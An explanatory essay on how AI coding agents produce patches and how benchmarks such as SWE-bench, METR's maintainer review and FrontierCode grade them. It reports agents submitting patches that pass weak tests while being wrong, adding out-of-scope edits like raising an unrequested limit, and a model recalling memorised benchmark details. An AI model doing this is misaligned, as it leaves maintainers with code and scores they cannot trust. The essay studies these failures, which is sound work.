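# Why AI-written code often needs human editing before it is merged, and where one-line fixes succeed

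## What happens between a generated change and merged code

AI code generation is the use of language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce more of it, to write and change software. Older tools suggested the next line or two while a programmer typed. Most of the attention now goes to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until they submit a change. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues studied a sample of June 2026 activity on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, that covered 3.2 million users. Code from these agents often runs correctly, but the people in charge of the software still rewrite or reject much of it.

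Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores the files together with their history. Each step in that history is a commit. Most projects have one main version of the code, and people work on a separate copy, called a branch, so that unfinished work doesn't affect the main version. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the main code. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes, reads the proposal, comments on particular lines and may ask for revisions. If the maintainer accepts the proposal, they merge it, and the change becomes part of the main code. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's open-source projects, and its manual page *About pull requests* gives the same order of events: branch, commit, open, review, merge.

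What the maintainer reads is a diff (or patch), the list of lines that a change adds and removes. Take an invented case. A shop runs a small invoicing program in the language Go, and somebody reports that the total on every invoice leaves out the last item. The function that adds up the prices goes through the items one by one and stops one too early, which programmers call an off-by-one error. The fix looks like this:

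```diff
--- a/invoice.go
+++ b/invoice.go
@@ -12,7 +12,7 @@
 // Total adds up the prices on an invoice.
 func Total(items []Item) int {
 	sum := 0
-	for i := 0; i < len(items)-1; i++ {
+	for i := 0; i < len(items); i++ {
 		sum += items[i].Price
 	}
 	return sum
```

The minus marks the removed line and the plus marks the added line. `len(items)` is the number of items, and the bug was the "-1" after it. The unmarked lines are context, which lets a reader (and the program that applies the patch) find the right place. GNU's *Unified Format*, from the manual of the standard diff tool, gives three lines on each side as the default. The numbers between the @ signs show that the excerpt covers seven lines starting at line 12, both before and after the change. A contiguous block of changed lines is a hunk, and a diff can have many hunks in many files. This one has one hunk and edits one line, though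 most statistics on change size would count two, one removed and one added.

Most repositories also contain tests, small programs that call the real code with known inputs and report an error if the answer is wrong. Maintainers seldom take a contributor's word that the tests pass. They set up continuous integration, a service that builds the project and runs its tests automatically on each proposal and shows the results on the pull request. A project can make some of these checks compulsory, and then, as GitHub's *Status checks* explains, they must pass before anyone can merge. (GitHub reports a job that it skipped as a success, so a green mark does not always mean that something ran.)

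### How an agent produces the diff

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, the prompt. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are often a few characters of code each, and produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool, such as one that lists a folder, opens a file or runs a command. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

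For the invoice bug, the agent starts from the report, searches the files for something like "total", and opens `invoice.go` and the tests beside it. Finding the place that has to change is called localisation, and here it takes a minute at most. Then the agent edits the loop, builds the program and runs the tests. Any error text is added to the prompt, so the next edit can take it into account. When the tests pass, the agent submits the diff, in some set-ups by opening the pull request itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests, except that the agent also runs the tests at the start to see what fails. Longer jobs repeat these steps many more times. In the Copilot sample, Liu and colleagues counted 761 million model calls over 13 million sessions, close to sixty a session, with nearly one tool run for every call.

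Each round makes the prompt longer, but a model can only take into account a limited number of tokens at once. This limit is its context window, and the model's own output counts towards it. Large codebases do not fit, so the agent has to select what to read, and a long session can still fill the window. When that happens, Codex and Claude Code compact the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version and continuing from there. Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, so an agent that read the project's style rules at the start could be working without them by the end.

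### The gates

A diff submitted by an agent has to pass a series of checks before it reaches the main code, in roughly this order.

1. The code parses. It has to be grammatical Go. If the edit had dropped the brace that closes the loop, the compiler could not tell where the function ends.
2. The code compiles. Grammatical code can still refer to things that do not exist. Had the agent typed `len(item)`, the line would parse and then fail, because nothing in the function has the name `item`. (Python has no such step, so there the same slip would show up only when the line ran.)
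3. The existing tests pass. Say the shop has one test for invoices, which checks that an empty invoice comes to 0. It passes with the fix. It passed with the bug too, which is how nobody noticed.
4. The change solves the stated problem. Three items at 500, 700 and 800 cents came to 1,200 under the old code and come to 2,000 under the new. A new test can hold the program to that answer from now on.
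5. The change breaks nothing else. Suppose whoever wrote the receipt printer had run into the bug months ago and worked around it by adding the last price again. The corrected function would now make every receipt too high, and unless some test covers receipts, the test results would look fine. A careful reviewer searches for every place that uses `Total`. In this shop there are two, and neither has a workaround.
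6. The change fits the project's conventions: names, formatting, where a piece of code belongs, how much one pull request should touch. Here the one-line fix has almost nothing to get wrong, since it takes over the style of the line it replaces.
7. A person accepts responsibility for it. Somebody has to answer for the code when it fails next spring.

People remain responsible for a change, but a machine can fully check whether it parses, compiles and passes the existing tests. It can check whether the change solves the problem and leaves the rest of the code working only where somebody has written tests for those things, and the receipt printer example shows how limited those tests can be. A machine can also check some conventions. A style checker can detect bad spacing, but it usually won't detect that the project already has a function for the job.

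Some large projects have written down most of these gates for AI tools. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page requires the tool to try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, write a fix, build it, and verify that it works. The fix must add no build warnings and must pass the kernel's style script. The tool may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, because only a human can legally do that. The human who signs takes full responsibility. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, also holds the human contributor accountable for whatever a tool wrote, and lets maintainers judge whether a change is worth the time to review.

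Now consider a different patch for the same complaint.

```diff
--- a/invoice.go
+++ b/invoice.go
@@ -7,7 +7,7 @@
 }
 
 // maxItems is the most lines an invoice may have.
-const maxItems = 50
+const maxItems = 500
 
 // Total adds up the prices on an invoice.
 func Total(items []Item) int {
@@ -15,5 +15,13 @@
 	for i := 0; i < len(items)-1; i++ {
 		sum += items[i].Price
 	}
-	return sum
+	return sum + priceOfLast(items)
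 }
+
+// priceOfLast returns the price of the last item.
+func priceOfLast(items []Item) int {
+	if len(items) == 0 {
+		return 0
+	}
+	return items[len(items)-1].Price
+}
--- a/invoice_test.go
+++ b/invoice_test.go
@@ -7,3 +7,10 @@
 		t.Fatal("an empty invoice should total 0")
 	}
 }
+
+func TestLastItem(t *testing.T) {
+	items := []Item{{"pen", 500}}
+	if Total(items) < 0 {
+		t.Fatal("total is negative")
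+	}
+}
```

This compiles. An empty invoice still comes to 0 and the three items come to 2,000. `Total` now returns the same answer as the one-line version for every possible invoice, so both patches would get the same result on any test of the total.

Most maintainers would still reject the patch. The loop still stops early and the patch adds the missing amount afterwards, so the next person to read the function has to work out why. The helper `priceOfLast` duplicates one that, say, the project already has in another file as `lastPrice`. The patch also raises the limit on invoice length from 50 to 500, which nobody asked for and which may affect the layout of the printed form. The new test would have passed before the fix, because it only checks that the total of a one-item invoice is not negative, and the old code gave a total of 0.

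### How a benchmark grades a patch

Researchers who score thousands of patches can't practically ask a maintainer about each one, so they mostly rely on automated checks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method in *SWE-bench*, which turns the history of twelve popular Python projects into a set of tasks. They collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests for each one with and without the human fix, and kept the 2,294 that installed and ran properly and in which the fix made at least one failing test pass.

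If the invoice program had been one of those projects, the customer's complaint would be the task description and the repository just before the fix would be the starting point. The human's one-line change would be the reference patch, which the benchmark uses to calibrate the task. The model would receive the complaint and the old code, but not the tests, and would have to return a patch.

The benchmark's automated grader then decides whether the patch counts as a solution. It restores the old code, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs all the tests. Fail-to-pass tests are the ones that failed because of the bug, here the three-item invoice. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the patch and must still pass, like the one for the empty invoice; the median SWE-bench task has 51 of them. A single failure in either group makes the whole attempt unsuccessful,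 according to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a study that uses the official grading service. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

Nobody reads the diff, so the patch with the redundant helper and the stray change to `maxItems` would get the same score as the one-line fix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed.

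The tests can also reject good fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers pick out 500 of the clearer tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard score for coding models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that it reviewed 138 of those tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a good fix that uses a different name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks but missed this one. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task word for word, for at least some tasks, and it stopped reporting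 the score.

High scores on SWE-bench Verified come mostly from small bug fixes. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the engineers who screened the tasks estimated that 39% would take under fifteen minutes for someone who knows the code. The human fixes for these tasks changed five lines on average. Later benchmarks cover other languages and longer tasks, and some no longer draw on old pull requests.

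As of late 2026, the best agents often complete most of the work in changes of several hundred lines to unfamiliar codebases. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 new tasks chosen for difficulty, with a median reference patch of 471 changed lines. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and about a quarter of each model's runs earned full credit. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) used ten tasks from private company codebases, and the best combination of model and harness, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%.

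## Why passing the tests is not enough

Django is a framework for building websites in Python, and by Brand and Denain's count nearly half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks come from it. One of them concerns the command that opens a PostgreSQL database. The task is to have Django start the database's own client program and pass it the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program gives another on starting it. The developers' fix and the patch from one leading agent differ, in simplified form, by a single call:

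```python
# the developers' fix
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# an agent's patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

An environment variable can only hold text, so the developers' fix uses `str()` to convert the password to text. The agent's patch leaves out this conversion. If a user's settings file has the password as the number 1234 instead of the text '1234', the developers' version works, but the agent's version stops with an error before the client opens. Both versions pass the test that came with the developers' fix because its password, 'secret', is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 agent patches that leave out the conversion and pass the benchmark, but fail when a test uses a password that isn't text.

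A test checks only the inputs its writer thought of. SWE-bench tests were usually written to accompany one particular fix, so their writers had no reason to guard against mistakes a different programmer might make. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn, whose function for fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values had trouble with missing data. The test removes both x and y from the same five rows, so a patch that skips a row only when both values are missing would pass the test but fail on a row missing only one.

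The grader also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, which leaves out most of the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a Django patch that changed how the framework encodes session data (the information it keeps about a logged-in visitor). The patch passed, but a test in a file the grader didn't run showed that the existing decoding function could no longer read the encoded data.

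Sometimes the grader gets the test results wrong. It determines which tests passed by parsing their printed output, and in one Django task it treated the sentence "Tests altering of the primary key." as the name of a test. After *UTBoost* (2025) fixed the parser, 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted as solutions.

A patch can also pass the tests with extra code in it, like the stray change to `maxItems` in the invoice program. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured how much extra code 18 models wrote, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They took 6,728 passing patches from SWE-bench Verified, removed one block of changed lines at a time and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch could be removed without any test failing. Of these removable blocks, 89% changed what the program does, for example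 by hiding an error on some nearby input.

Human developers also leave unneeded code. Their patches for the same tasks came out at about 14%, slightly worse than the agents'. Goel and colleagues also tried a second measure, which counts a block as needed if it brings the program closer to the developers' version. On that measure the developers come out 4.5 points ahead, but it favours them almost by construction, so I would not read much into either ranking. The result on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of 113 longer tasks, is more telling. Models that solved more of its tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59).

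### How often a passing patch is wrong

Researchers were studying automatic program repair long before language models could do it. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests, and "correct" only if it does what the project needs. One way to check whether a plausible patch is correct is to run it and the reference patch on the same inputs and compare their behavior.

Wang and colleagues compared 877 passing patches from three agents of the time with the human-written patches for the same issues. They first ran each project's full set of tests, and 7.8% of the agents' patches failed. Then they gave a language model both patches for each issue, along with the code that calls the changed functions, and asked it for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. They ran each candidate test 20 times per patch and discarded those with inconsistent results. For 29.6% of the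 agents' patches, at least one test consistently passed with one patch and failed with the other.

Some differences in behaviour are clearly mistakes, though not all are. The algebra library sympy has a setting that leaves expressions unsimplified, and creating an ordinary point with that setting on crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was on. This fixed the crash and passed the tests, but the library now accepted points that had imaginary coordinates, which the developers' fix still rejects.

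Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. Half of the 22 fixed the reported problem but broke something else. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which holds only if wrong patches are spread evenly among the patches that differ.

Yu and colleagues found a higher rate by writing harder tests. In their system, a language model writes tests for the code around the reference fix, then produces incorrect versions of the fix that still pass, and writes more tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the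 main case but missed others.

These tests derive from the reference fix, so they can check for behavior that the issue doesn't require. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines 55 Django patches that count as wrong, nearly all because they fail the harder tests. For 32 of them, the issue may not require what the failing test checks. The same objection applies to the password case, since a reviewer could reasonably doubt that Django needs to handle a password entered as a number. If the proportion of 32 in 55 held for all the rejected patches, the 19.78% would fall to about 8%, close to Wang and colleagues' 11%. The samples differ, so this is only a rough check, but both figures are far below the half of patches that maintainers turned down.

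### METR's maintainer review

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to know whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified would resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. Its earlier check (METR, 2025) covered only 18 tasks and one model, and used its own staff as reviewers. This time it recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

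The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them. The main analysis uses the 265 that had passed the automated grader, and the number per model ranged from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A side check covered the 31 that had failed.

METR placed each patch in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, and maintainers reviewed it on GitHub. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They accepted it or requested changes, named its main problem, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being mergeable. METR made the review slightly easier for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

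A low acceptance rate could reflect strict reviewers as much as poor patches. To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but on average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. Reviewers disagree in other settings too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgments for each. All five agreed on 62% of the patches.

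METR then divides each model's acceptance rate by the acceptance rate for human patches. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches and 68% of human patches, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. METR counts a patch that fails the tests as refused.

On this scale the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap can be roughly reconstructed from the test results. Five models attempted 95 tasks each, and 265 of the 475 attempts, or 56%, passed the tests. Subtracting 34.9 points leaves about 21% that the maintainers accepted, and dividing by 0.68 to make the adjustment gives 31%, about 25 points below the automated score. The maintainers therefore accepted about 37% of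 the patches that passed the tests, or 55% after the adjustment, which is where "roughly half" comes from.

The 68% baseline is the least certain number here because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true rate could be between about 54% and 81%, and METR's error margins leave out that uncertainty. The adjusted gap would still be about 17 points at the low end and about 30 at the high end. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. METR also tried counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, and the models' scores still came out at roughly half.

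### Why the maintainers refused

METR grouped the refusals by main reason. A core functionality failure means that the patch doesn't solve the issue or has bugs of its own. Patches in another group break other code, though they may solve the issue. The correction to the invoice total would belong there, because it would have made every receipt too high. The code quality group covers code that is too wordy or ignores the project's standards, and the duplicate helper `priceOfLast` would belong there. A few refusals had no recorded reason.

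The mix of outcomes changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on the acceptance rate, but it produced working patches with poor code quality on many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests. It would therefore score clearly higher on tests, even though a maintainer would have merged about as much as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

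The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the differences come from the projects or the reviewers.

METR also used the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Nearly all the tasks are short, so the exact lengths are uncertain, but METR is confident that the difference between them is large.

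It is much less clear whether maintainers' acceptance is also improving more slowly than test scores. METR estimates that it is improving 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error is 5.5, so the evidence is weak. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference is only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

The study has other limits. All the patches came from one harness, and each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and does not claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work. Continuous integration was not available on the old versions of the projects, so the maintainers could not see style checks or test results and had to rely on METR's statement that the patches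 had passed the tests.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and a lot has changed since. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the blind review with 2026 models. As late as November 2026, Goel and colleagues still cited METR's result as evidence of what maintainers would merge. Their own findings suggest that needless code, at least, no longer sets most leading models apart from human developers, but they did not ask any maintainers.

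A maintainer's approval is also imperfect evidence that a fix is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the main workload slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests did not cover.

### When the tests refuse a good patch

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. But the 31 patches were left over from a pilot and a second check, so they weren't a random sample. The maintainers also refused many patches that passed, so their refusal of a failing patch doesn't show that the test result was correct.

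OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 tasks and found that 35.5% had tests that require details of one implementation, like the function name in the pylint task. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that the task description never mentions. For example, one sympy task describes a single fault in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). The original pull request fixed three faults and its tests check all three, so a model that fixes only the one described fails.

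These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because all 138 tasks were ones that o3 had trouble with. As Wu and colleagues point out, a sample of failures can't give the rate for all tasks. By OpenAI's standard, about 82 of the 138 were flawed, so at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% after inspecting 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. The two teams used different standards for what counts as a flaw, and in many of these tasks, how much a good engineer should infer from the issue is a matter of opinion.

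Models can also pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess about which Django version had introduced it.

OpenAI at first recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited this benchmark, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one in the project's own code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged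 task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the engineers found tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. This was the most common fault they identified in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, had reviewed a set of SWE-Bench Pro attempts and judged about a third of the verdicts wrong. Datacurve has a competing benchmark to promote, but its figure is close to OpenAI's.

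Stricter tests are only a partial remedy. When Yu and colleagues manually checked the tests they had added, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix, and they had to loosen or remove them.

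## What maintainers require beyond working code

Stricter tests still check only behaviour, so they can't detect the stray change to `maxItems` or the duplicate helper that a maintainer would object to. In June 2026, Cognition launched FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to turn such objections into checks. Cognition has a stake in the results because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models.

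Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks. They took them from projects they maintain, 36 in all, and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task the maintainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a patch in that project. The criteria fall along six axes:

- behavioural correctness: the patch solves the problem
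- regression safety: it breaks nothing else
- mechanical cleanliness: it passes the project's build, lint and style checks
- test correctness: the agent's own tests capture the behaviour in question
- scope: it touches only what it needs to
- code quality: it follows the project's conventions and sound design, and other people can read it

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning the maintainer would not merge a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as a point of style. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose the maintainer of the invoice program gives four points for a correct total, two for leaving other code working, two for scope, one for naming and one for a helpful comment, and only the last two are non-blockers. The one-line fix without a comment then scores nine out of ten, while the same fix with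 `maxItems` raised to 500 scores zero.

### The unwritten requirements

Scope is the easiest of these to measure. Lu and colleagues combine three kinds of limits: a list of files the agent may or may not touch, a cap on the number of changed lines or files, and a language model's judgement of whether the edits stay in the right place, for example inside one function. For the invoice bug, a list that allows only `invoice.go` and its test file would permit the change to `maxItems`, because that line is also in `invoice.go`. A size cap might block the whole patch, which adds ten lines to that file, compared with one for the one-line fix. But if an agent made the one-line fix and also raised `maxItems`, only the judgement about location would catch the extra change.

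Limits like these can also rule out a good fix that the maintainer didn't think of. To check for this, each task's author tries to write a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. The author also tries to pass with a wrong or half-finished patch, as a lazy programmer might.

It is harder to check by machine whether a patch reuses the project's existing helpers. FrontierCode has a language model judge such questions by reading the diff alongside a written instruction from the maintainer and giving a score that must reach a threshold. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of criterion is much harder to get right than a test, because two working patches can differ on every point of quality. They therefore have each author write four solutions of different quality and check that the rubric spreads their scores between 0 and 100%.

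Some local conventions are written down, and a command can often check them. One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. Under its guidelines, contributors must run `make` and confirm that it leaves no further changes, since any changes would mean the code was badly formatted. New tests must use a particular testing library or plain POSIX shell scripts, and they never run unless the contributor adds them to a build file. The agent receives these rules with the task. Other conventions exist only as patterns in the code, such as where error messages go or which of two similar functions people use. For these, the grading again depends on the language model.

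Maintainers also want new tests that would have caught the bug. FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail. `TestLastItem`, the test in the rejected invoice patch, passes there, so the patch fails the criterion. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it is weaker for new features, because a test that calls a function missing from the old code will always fail there, even if it checks nothing useful about the function.

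In October 2026 Cognition released a second version of the benchmark with more weight on what it calls thoroughness. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) defines the thoroughness criteria as unstated correctness conditions that an agent can be expected to infer from the request and the existing code. A typical criterion covers a bug that the request reports in one part of the code but that also exists in a sibling part. Suppose the invoice program also prints quotes, and the function that totals a quote has its own copy of the loop, which also stops one item early. An agent that fixes only `Total` resolves the customer's complaint about invoices, but the shop will keep sending out quotes that are too low.

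Maintainers want fixes to be thorough but also to stay within scope, and these demands can conflict. An agent that repairs the quotes goes beyond the request, and so does an agent that raises `maxItems`. Here it is fairly clear that only the first change is justified, because the quote function has the same defect and nobody had reported trouble with the limit on items. Other cases are often less clear. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified classified the sympy task, which describes one fault and tests for three, as flawed. A maintainer might consider the same task a fair demand for thoroughness if a careful reader of the function would have found the other two faults. In FrontierCode, the maintainer decides such cases task by task.

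### Two versions of the same warning

The last requirement is to avoid choices that make later changes harder, which is central to the jsonschema task. The program prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and replace every existing warning with a call to it. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the output channel programs use to report problems.

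Most of the work is searching, but some warnings run over several lines. Here are two ways to handle them, in simplified form:

```cpp
// the maintainer accepts this
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Few projects need that.\n";

// the maintainer refuses this
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Few projects need that.\n";
```

In C++, `<<` sends text to an output stream, and `std::cerr` is the stream for standard error. Both versions print the same two lines in the same place, so no test of the program's output can distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.8, the best-scoring model at the launch, consistently chose the `std::cerr` version and failed the task every time, because one of the blockers requires the other version.

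The refused version works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` prints to the same stream as `std::cerr`. If the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the whole message moves to the file in the accepted version, but in the refused version the second line still appears on the screen until somebody finds and fixes every place that does this. Being able to make such a change in one place is a large part of the reason for having the function.

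The model's patch is partly defensible, because the task requires warnings to go to standard error, which makes the two streams the same. Simply calling `LOG_WARNING()` for each line would have been worse, since it would repeat the prefix every time. In a real review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the contributor would fix the problem in a minute or two. FrontierCode gives the patch zero, the same score as a patch that doesn't compile. Like METR's review, it grades first submissions, so a zero could mean that a patch needs a minute of editing or a full rewrite.

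### What the FrontierCode scores mean

The launch version had 150 tasks. Cognition reports results for the full set, the 100 hardest tasks (Main) and the 50 hardest (Diamond). It runs each model five times at each reasoning setting, averages the runs, and publishes the result from the best setting. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on the full set but only 3.8% on Diamond.

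A later revision, version 1.1, changed the rules on internet use so that a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Version 2.0 changed the tasks. Compared with version 1.1, they come from 55% more repositories and carry 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions touch 67% more files and change 89% more lines on average. Cognition published results for both versions side by side, with each model at its best setting.

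| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 (Main) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Scores are lower on version 2.0 because its tasks are harder and its rubrics stricter, so the drop doesn't show whether the models got worse. For the same reason, the rise on Main from 34.3% in June to 54.6% for Opus 5.5 is only a rough measure of progress. Rankings within one version are more reliable. The eight models are within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and spread over 28 points on version 2.0.

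Opus 5.5's 45.5% is an average score, not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. Suppose a model tries a task five times. Three attempts fail a blocker and score zero, and the other two clear all the blockers and score 90% and 80%. The average is 34%, although 40% of the attempts passed. Since no attempt can score more than 100%, the average score can never be higher than the pass rate at the same setting. So Opus 5.5 cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in somewhat more. The pass rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work either, because Cognition picked hard tasks.

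Nobody seems to have published FrontierCode scores for the newest flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The previous Fable, 5.1, scored 50.9% on version 1.1, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The nearest evidence on the two new models is about work in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them on real tasks from inside Epoch AI, and neither met its standard for an employee.

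How far to trust the benchmark depends partly on Cognition, which competes with the companies whose models it ranks and is also a customer of at least one of them. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) is a promotional interview with Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, who calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would leave running overnight inside Devin. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent training on them, so outsiders can't check the rubrics. Still, the results don't appear to favour Cognition's own SWE-2, which is third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

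Lu and colleagues also say that FrontierCode misjudges far fewer patches than older benchmarks. They report a false positive rate 81% below that of SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere in the same announcement they apply the 81% to all misjudgements and all the leading benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro is a weak comparison, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some of the improvement must come from a tool that uses a language model to adjust the tests to the names an agent chose. It would have passed the good pylint patches that failed because they didn't name a function `get_annotation`. Letting a model edit the tests also introduces errors, and outsiders can't easily tell how many.

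### When agents extend their own code

FrontierCode tests a single change to code that people wrote, but the problems caused by a poor design usually appear with the next change or the one after that. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured these problems by having agents extend their own code. An agent starts with an empty folder and a description of a small program. When it finishes, it gets a new description that extends the program and must build on what it wrote before. Each step is a checkpoint, and the benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total.

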